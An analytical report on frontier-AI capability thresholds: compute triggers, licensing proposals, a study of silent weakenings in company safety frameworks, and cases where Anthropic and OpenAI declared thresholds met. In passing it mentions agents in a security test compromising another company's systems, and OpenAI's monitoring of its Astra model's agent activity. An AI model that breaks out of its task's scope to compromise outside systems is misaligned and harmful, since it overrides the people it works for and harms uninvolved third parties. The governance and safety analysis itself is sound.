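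Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which computation is counted. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the large first stage in which a model learns from text, while the EU's law counts all the computation used to improve a model before its release. In 2024, later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case Heim and Koessler knew of. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, has become relatively more important. A model that used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training and another 4 × 10²⁴ in reinforcement learning would total 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross the EU's threshold, but it would fall below that threshold if only pre-training counted.

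Proposals for international agreements differ widely on how much training compute to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give numbers. Those four would ban training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of them would also require a licence or monitoring above a lower threshold, set in each case at a hundredth of the ban threshold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that gap gives about three years and four months of warning, a far wider buffer than any company has promised in its framework. The warning would be shorter if algorithms also improved.

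Because of this uncertainty, Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and examine the model closely, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. An error in the threshold would then lead mostly to unnecessary or late tests, while the same error in a rule that banned a release would have far more serious consequences.

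### The 2025 threshold survey

Experts broadly share this view of compute. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists how far they agreed with 98 statements. In autumn 2024, they invited 268 members of an OECD network of AI experts and 111 researchers outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished the survey.

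Participants disagreed about what role compute thresholds should have. Some valued them because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them, while others warned that developers can game them and that they quickly stop working. Participants widely agreed, however, that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable.

Participants also generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds on their own, and that different thresholds should serve different purposes. One might trigger closer examination of a model, while another might stop its development. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, that governments could enforce and that would last as the technology changed. Most thought a company should announce publicly when a model crosses a threshold. They did not agree on what else the company should do then, how to justify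 a particular threshold, or how many levels there should be.

The agreement has some value because the sample included people from government, business, universities and civil society. It is weaker evidence that thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked this, that their questions may have implied it, and that some participants still raised doubts. More than half of those invited did not respond, and people who like thresholds may have been more willing to spend time on 98 statements about them.

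The survey's 13 groups of questions covered who should set thresholds, when to check them, what to do when a model crosses one, and how thresholds should change as AI improves. None was about when an obligation should end. Most legislation and most licensing proposals have the same gap.

### Licensing proposals

A licensing trigger stops a developer until the regulator agrees, whereas a reporting trigger lets the developer continue while the regulator reads the report. False alarms and rules that nobody knows how to lift therefore do more harm under licensing.

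In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. These early proposals were brief, and neither explained when a class of models would stop needing a licence. Revoking a licence penalises a developer but does not exempt one whose models have turned out to be harmless. A rule based on GPT-4 would now cover many models far behind the frontier, including ones that anyone can download.

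*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a later version, based on compute. Only developers who accepted oversight would be allowed to train potentially risky frontier models, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. The paper describes the burden as small because only a few companies can do such training runs, and only once or twice a year. The burden would stay small only if the compute threshold rose with the largest models. Under a fixed threshold, the system would cover more companies every year, and a developer could leave only by giving up training above the threshold.

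Company proposals became more detailed in 2026, though not about thresholds. OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified some parts, above all the pre-emption of state law, far more fully than the threshold definitions and measurement methods on which the rest depended. Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, complained that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with stricter rules later if AI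 became more threatening. He was less clear about how the rules might be loosened.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Amodei argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to build it safely. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes each principle. The principles differ considerably in how the duty would end.

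A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. This duty starts with an event and ends when the company finishes the assessment, so it can't keep switching on and off. Frontier companies would also have to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. The only threshold for that duty is being a frontier company, and it would presumably last as long as the company remained one.

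The licensing element is mandatory testing by the government or organisations it licenses. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A block should logically end when the risk becomes acceptable, so the process would need to define what evidence could show that, how soon a company could ask again and who would decide. Article 52's requirement of a six-month wait and new reasons could be used to set when a company may ask again, though six months is a long time to hold back a model that might be obsolete by then.

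Under the proposed "speed limit", a company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait for a set period before using it to improve later models. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), while Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the shorter period. He assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of models would follow once AI began improving itself. On that assumption, waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months.

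A fixed waiting period is very stable because nobody has to judge whether the danger has passed. But it ends on schedule whether the tests were reassuring, alarming or unfinished, so it protects people only if somebody uses the time. Anthropic handled another delay better by setting both a date and a condition, although it decides for itself whether the condition is met. It postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and said it would wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory.

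Amodei's last principle is to moderate the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry. The limit would presumably have no effect once progress slowed. Depending on the rate of progress makes it the least stable of the five principles, because a rate is harder to measure than a level. METR's estimates for Anthropic, for example, ranged widely.

Amodei also opposes letting a federal law override state laws broadly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling for a federal law that is mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". State duties would then continue if Congress or a president lifted the federal ones, so obligations would be harder to remove by accident. Developers would also face several triggers with different thresholds and exits.

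The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each successive threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The proposal doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

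Under this scheme, a developer lifts the limit at one level by showing sufficient safeguards, and the next threshold then applies. This avoids the ratchet problem because the exit depends on safeguards, which a developer can improve. It also means no level is permanently out of bounds. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, concludes that the principles amount to having no limits. That is about right if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if an independent body judges them, since a developer that can't satisfy that body has to stop.

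OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it 50% would have a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. On a fixed, secret text, the result should be highly repeatable, as a trigger requires. But a model can become more capable through better tools or longer reasoning without predicting text any better, so perplexity would miss those gains, which is also the main weakness of training compute. Perplexity also doesn't match OpenAI's own condition for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what models do, because it could stay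 the same while a model's reasoning became harder to follow.

None of these proposals is law. Stanton reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, and that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. If he is right, the only thresholds binding American developers in 2027 will be those set by the states and by the companies themselves.

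## How companies have rewritten their own triggers

A company can change its own thresholds far more easily than a legislature can change a law. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its scaling policy, and the board approves them. Companies have made such changes often, and they have usually loosened the existing commitments they changed.

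### The silent revision study

For *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven, commitment by commitment.

A commitment is any statement in which a company takes on a practice, whether it writes "will" or only "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording at the same strength is not. For each material change, Zhu read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, to check whether someone reading only that account would learn that this commitment had changed,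 and in which direction.

The 710 entries consist of about 540 commitments from the older versions and 173 that companies added later. Companies left 43% of the older commitments materially unchanged and strengthened 14%. The other 43% were weakened, removed or moved to another document, and they account for 75% of the changes to existing commitments.

Zhu's 75% counts commitments as weakened even if companies tightened them in one respect while loosening them in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. The 75% also excludes additions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would be 48% of all material changes. Companies were therefore loosening old promises while making new ones, and the new ones do little for anyone who relied on an old one.

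Companies published some account of the revision for eight of the pairs, while xAI published none for its four. Of the 392 material changes in those eight pairs, companies omitted 30% from their accounts and mentioned the general subject of another 34% without saying what had changed or in which direction. Readers therefore could not fully identify 64% of the changes from the accounts. That share was 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings. Companies omitted weakenings and strengthenings at almost the same rate, 33% and 30%, so the gap is mainly due to vaguer descriptions of weakenings.

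Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite ran to about 14,000 words but did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes. A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, would have shown them all. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its other revisions but not for this one, which was its largest.

Claude models did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries. Other runs of Claude checked the results, but no second person coded anything independently. The models agreed closely on whether a change was a weakening, scoring at least 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On whether the company had announced the change, two further Claude models scored only about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the share of omitted changes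 fell from 53% to 30%, while the share of weakenings fell only from 67% to 64%. The weakening figure is therefore much more reliable than the omission figure. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies under study, so a check with another company's models would help, although the weakening share is still 67% without Anthropic's revisions.

### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Sixty-nine of the material changes concerned triggers and thresholds. Companies omitted 18% of these, the lowest rate for any kind of change, but did not fully identify 60% of them. Zhu found that these revisions repeatedly removed a numerical value.

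| Revision | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress speeds up substantially, for example twofold, from 2020–2024 rates | AI progress speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | A risk report every three to six months |
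| xAI, June 2026 | Model is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | xAI judges whether each risk is acceptable |
| Naver, July 2026 | Tests every three months, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance | Assessments before and after launch |

A precise limit can still be a poor one. Under xAI's old rule, a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have passed. But outsiders could at least check the result and argue that the limit was too generous. They can't do that when the company only promises to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

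Google DeepMind's revision, which the company said "sharpened" its definitions, also narrowed its threshold. The earlier version covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, while the later one covers only a model that "has been used" that way. DeepMind previously would have had to act once a model had the ability, but now it can wait until the acceleration has happened, which makes the threshold a lagging signal, like bank capital.

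Its next revision, in April 2026, was better, strengthening ten commitments and weakening six. But the changelog fully identified only eight of the ten changes that strengthened commitments, and none of those that weakened them.

Companies sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework file with one that no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. Copies of "version 1.1" downloaded a few weeks apart could therefore contain different rules.

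### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has redefined one threshold more often than any other, the point at which AI speeds up AI research itself.

| Version | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None for research, but one for models able to copy themselves and adapt without human help |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
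| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with "progress" meaning AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) merged the two levels, removing the lower one. At that level, the company had promised to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals. As Williams and Freund point out, it no longer commits to writing one, although its risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

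The April change responded to readers who were unsure whether the February wording meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These are very different. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an ordinary year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would therefore be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers who became twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that, because doubling the work may not double the progress.

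Anthropic said neither of the April updates significantly changed the policy's substance. Zhu traced this revision separately and found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, but the two written summaries did not identify two of them.

The July revision also clarified that the pace of progress must double relative to its earlier rate, not relative to what it would have been without AI. Suppose that capabilities on some index have been rising by 14 points a year and would have slowed to 7 without AI's help, but AI keeps the pace at 14. Under Version 3.4 this does not count, and the pace would have to reach 28. Anthropic argues that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives no particular reason to expect acceleration. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also means that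 AI could do most of the company's research without crossing this part of the threshold, as long as progress stayed steady. A separate threshold, for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, covers some of that danger.

These revisions look more like an honest attempt to settle a difficult definition than a plan to avoid the threshold. Anthropic gave its reasons in July and conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". The timing was still awkward, because the new wording took effect on 8 July and the evaluators in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) thought it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed their early warning threshold.

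The wording also had one advantage over DeepMind's because it applies when Anthropic observes "or expects" a doubling, so the company doesn't have to wait for the acceleration to happen. Anthropic relied on such expectations when it declared the threshold met in November, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

### Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with a threshold for "novel" chemical and biological weapons, and Version 3.3 rewrote the new threshold in May 2026.

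| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps a team | Replaces scarce experts whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Who the attackers are | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | For example, a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top institutions |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | As bad as COVID-19, or worse |
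| What to compare the model with | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The revision made the threshold easier to meet in some cases and harder in others. Suppose a model halves the time a skilled team needs to build a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a world-leading specialist. This could count as significant help under the February wording but would not meet the May wording. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would meet only the May wording. Zhu did not trace this revision, but his study's rule for mixed changes would count it as a weakening, which would hide the cases where the threshold became easier to meet.

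The comparison with 2023 is a real improvement, because a fixed date stops each release from raising the baseline for the next.

In its changelog, Anthropic explains the revision only as a way to "better track the threat model of concern". It did publish a redline, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the new threshold.

### From pausing to matching competitors

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to make them safe. It began to loosen this promise with Version 2.0 in October 2024, although most of the argument about the promise concerns its removal in February 2026. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Version 2.0 required the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and allowed simpler measures if they gave the same level of assurance.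 Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. Anthropic instead opened the changelog by saying that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was still committed to pausing a training run if the new model matched one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. In some circumstances it would also delete a model's weights. Version 3.0 of its policy removed both commitments.

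Anthropic's escape clause also changed, according to Williams and Freund. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it do so if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case for government action.

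Version 3.0 reversed the default, and the company now promises to delay development for safety in two situations. The first is if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and the company's own protection falls short of theirs.

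If instead one rival is three months behind with weak safeguards, neither promise applies. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic would have started from the stricter safeguards and had to justify any departure. Now the obligation applies only if someone shows that its conditions are met. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell, so uncertainty leaves the obligation off, whereas under precautionary activation uncertainty would turn it on.

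Anthropic also promised that, in more ordinary conditions, it would make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more. It would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

OpenAI added its own competitor clause in April 2025, in the second version of the framework it had first published in December 2023. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable protection. OpenAI disclosed the clause in its changelog. But Zhu found that the changelog did not mention a footnote under which smaller copies and fine-tuned versions of a model below "High" will ordinarily need no further safety measures. It also omitted the removal of a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. OpenAI weakened 30 of the 32 existing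 commitments that it materially changed.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 version lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Under the three clauses, a single developer that released a dangerous model without safeguards could give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a reason to reduce their own. Of these clauses, only Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards could lead a company to strengthen its protections.

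### Why a promise to pause is hard to believe

Economists call a promise time-inconsistent if it looks good when someone makes it but bad when the time comes to keep it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build flood defenses there. The government means it, but people build anyway because they expect that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them.

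A promise to pause has the same weakness. A company gives up little by making one while dangerous models are years away, and the promise earns trust from employees, customers and legislators. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company already has that trust and has spent the money to develop the model, and rivals are close behind. If everyone can see that the company will then prefer to continue, nobody should rely much on the promise.

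Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should bind themselves to rules. But an unbreakable rule will sometimes do harm in conditions its designers did not foresee. Susanne Lohmann studied a compromise in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and can overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. When an economic shock is small, the government gains too little from overruling the banker to justify the penalty. When a shock is large enough that the government would overrule, the banker adjusts policy just enough to prevent it. The best penalty is large enough to prevent routine interference but small enough that policy can still adjust in a crisis.

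The same idea applies to a company's promise to pause. Suppose that when a model reaches the threshold, there is an 80% chance that conditions are ordinary. Breaking the promise would then earn the company 10 and do harm worth 30 to everyone else. There is a 20% chance of an emergency, in which a reckless rival is about to take the lead. Breaking the promise would then earn the company 40, and keeping it would do harm worth 20 to everyone else.

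| Cost to the company of breaking its promise | In ordinary conditions | In an emergency | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Breaks it | Breaks it | 24 |
| 20 | Keeps it | Breaks it | 0 |
| 50 | Keeps it | Keeps it | 4 |

An escape clause therefore needs a penalty for using it. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, required a company that used the clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who helped develop the proposal, now thinks this would cause little alarm, because the evidence of danger would probably be as ambiguous as Anthropic's results on biology were. If he is right, the penalty for using the clause is closer to 5 than to 20.

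A larger penalty for breaking the promise would not always be enough. If the new model were so profitable that the company gained 45 by breaking the promise in ordinary conditions and only 40 in an emergency, any penalty that deterred it in ordinary conditions would also deter it in an emergency. Someone other than the company would then have to decide whether the emergency was real.

### The dispute over Anthropic's third version

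Karnofsky led the work on Version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks. He says the embarrassment of missing a public target is enough to make a company work urgently on safeguards.

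Targets should therefore be "ambitious but achievable". Protection against jailbreaks fit that description, and Anthropic achieved a good deal. Protecting model weights from the most capable states did not, and staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the threshold was far away. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, which he would finish faster if he aimed for a personal best rather than a world record.

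Version 3.0 therefore introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Early results give Karnofsky some support. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal that, by 1 January 2027, it would be able to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all participants in its public reward program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October. But the company chose the goal and judged the result, and early completion could also mean the goal was too easy.

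The critics' complaint is largely about trust. Williams and Freund report that people felt Anthropic had made the pause promise look more binding than it was. The company had called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate measures, but put the escape clause in a footnote. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He also says he would have argued for a much less ambitious first policy if he had known people would treat loosening it later as dishonorable.

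The critics have the stronger case on this point. People trust a company's promise because they expect the company to keep it even when doing so is against its interests. People trusted Anthropic in this way for more than two years, and its freedom to revise the policy all along doesn't change what it had encouraged them to believe.

Karnofsky is more persuasive on the separate question of whether the old promise was worth keeping. If Anthropic was never going to pause, the promise gave false reassurance and put pressure on its staff to find that models were below the threshold. Williams and Freund also thought a real pause was unlikely, even under the old policy. They preferred an open change to a late use of the escape clause, because using it late would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk.

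They still see the loss of the promise as a drawback. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and could have pushed governments to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the model's release would not have the same effect. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a set capability. A company could keep both promises whatever its rivals did, so neither has much of a time-inconsistency problem.

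### Telling learning from retreat

Companies say they revise thresholds because they have learned something, and sometimes that is true. A revision is more likely to reflect learning than a retreat from a commitment if the company made it before one of its models came near the threshold and explained what it had changed and why.

| Change | Was a model near the threshold? | Did the company explain it? |
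|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: self-copying models no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, October 2024: interim measures can replace a pause | No | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025: competitor clause | Not near "Critical", which it first thought possible 16 months later | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: twofold figure removed | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026: end of the pause promise | Within two years, by its leaders' estimate | Yes, at length |
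| Anthropic, February 2026: lower AI research threshold removed | Yes | Only in part |
| Anthropic, May 2026: biological threshold redefined | Unclear | Briefly |
| Anthropic, July 2026: AI research threshold redefined | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 2026: rewrite announced | Yes | In general terms |

The first change is the clearest case of learning. Anthropic had chosen the self-copying threshold as a placeholder. It later decided that models at that level didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, and said so while its models were still under ASL-2.

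Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped both the promise to pause and the lower research threshold, and the second change is harder to defend. The company dropped the pause promise before reaching the thresholds that would have required a pause. Karnofsky defends that timing, arguing that a change at the last possible moment would have set a worse example. But the lower research threshold was about to matter when Anthropic removed it. On 10 February, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic did keep much of the work that the threshold would have required, because it had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

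The timing of OpenAI's rewrite looks worse than anything else about it, because the company announced it as its model Astra neared the "Critical" level. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, and that OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and paused many projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. A company that only wanted to escape its rule would have little reason to accept those delays, so what a company gives up while rewriting a rule is also useful evidence of its motives.

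Neither question is decisive. A company can retreat early, when few people are watching, and some flaws in a definition become visible only when a real model comes close to meeting it. Late changes should therefore require stronger justification, but they should not automatically count as retreats.

If companies set thresholds at their best guess, new evidence should lead them to tighten about as often as they loosen. Instead, they have loosened three times as often as they have tightened. One innocent explanation is that the first versions were deliberately strict because nobody knew where the danger lay. That may well be true of Anthropic's early tests, but if so, outsiders should have expected companies to loosen their first commitments.

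Outsiders can ask these questions only if they know what has changed. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog that covers how and why the framework changed. A general description can satisfy either rule. In Zhu's sample, companies left 60% of changes at least partly unidentified before California's law took effect and 67% afterward, though three pairs before and five after are too few to judge the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Companies could also report how close their most capable model was to the threshold on the day they changed it.

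## Cases in which an AI threshold was declared met

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had met, or might have met, five capability thresholds. The companies initially acted without proof, in four cases because they could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold and in one because of expectations about future models. Each developer judged its own model, so these cases show how precautionary activation works when a company applies it to itself.

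### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The evidence included the small trial of weapon planning, in which participants with the model scored more than twice as high as those without it. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the threshold. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, but had not established that the model had crossed it. It ruled out a need for the next level of safeguards. The same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

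Anthropic could act at once because it had started early. In October 2024, it published plans for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring afterward, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The safeguards took effect seven months later. At 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rises by about eight points in that time, so a company that waited for the trigger before starting the same work would use up more than half of the 13.8-point buffer in the earlier example.

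Anthropic called the activation provisional and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Few triggers include any provision for relaxing safeguards, but Anthropic set no date for this one, did not specify what result would be sufficient, and kept the decision for itself. There is no public sign that it has used the provision. Its log of policy updates up to May 2026 lists no such step, though this is weak evidence because the log also omits the activation.

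An obligation can also be in force without working properly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of the same name, says that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter for chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic judged the risk to be higher as a result, though still no higher than "low". A rule that records only whether safeguards are on would not have revealed the gap.

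### OpenAI's "High" ratings

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology, which concerns meaningful help for novices, and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July, it declared a threshold met for the first time when it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, with those safeguards in place. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

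OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026 with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) still describes this as the first model the company "treated as" High. That wording records a decision about safeguards and leaves open whether the model had the ability.

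OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then. It does not say what evidence would lead it to remove them.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI tested its upcoming model Astra for a few days and consulted experts. On the evening of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

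OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cyber abilities. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level, but some training and testing met the new rules and continued. OpenAI moved the rest to more secure systems one workload at a time, beginning with safety research.

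The monitoring system has its own small precautionary trigger. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and the deadline forces a decision. The August announcement, by contrast, set no deadline for deciding whether Astra was Critical.

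The threshold explains the extra security and monitoring for Astra more clearly than it explains OpenAI's two-week pause in some training. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it paused in response to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents running a security test had compromised another company's systems. Astra was not involved. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed the company to a pause at the Critical level. It also reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, although the company had said only that it might be.

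OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement, while the assessment of the danger was getting worse. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical. The restart was consistent with OpenAI's conditions, which required better safeguards rather than a lower estimate of the model's abilities.

The evidence was much better by then. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore made a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several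 flaws in an operating system to gain full control.

OpenAI still had to use judgement to decide whether these results met the threshold. The first condition requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. But a working attack is strong evidence, and evaluators can see within minutes whether it works. Nobody can test a biological weapon in this way. That may be why Astra is the only one of the four precautionary cases in which the company later reported that the model had crossed the threshold.

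OpenAI released the model after judging that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The model had launched as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), so the whole process took at most five weeks. OpenAI planned to give the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more people working on defense.

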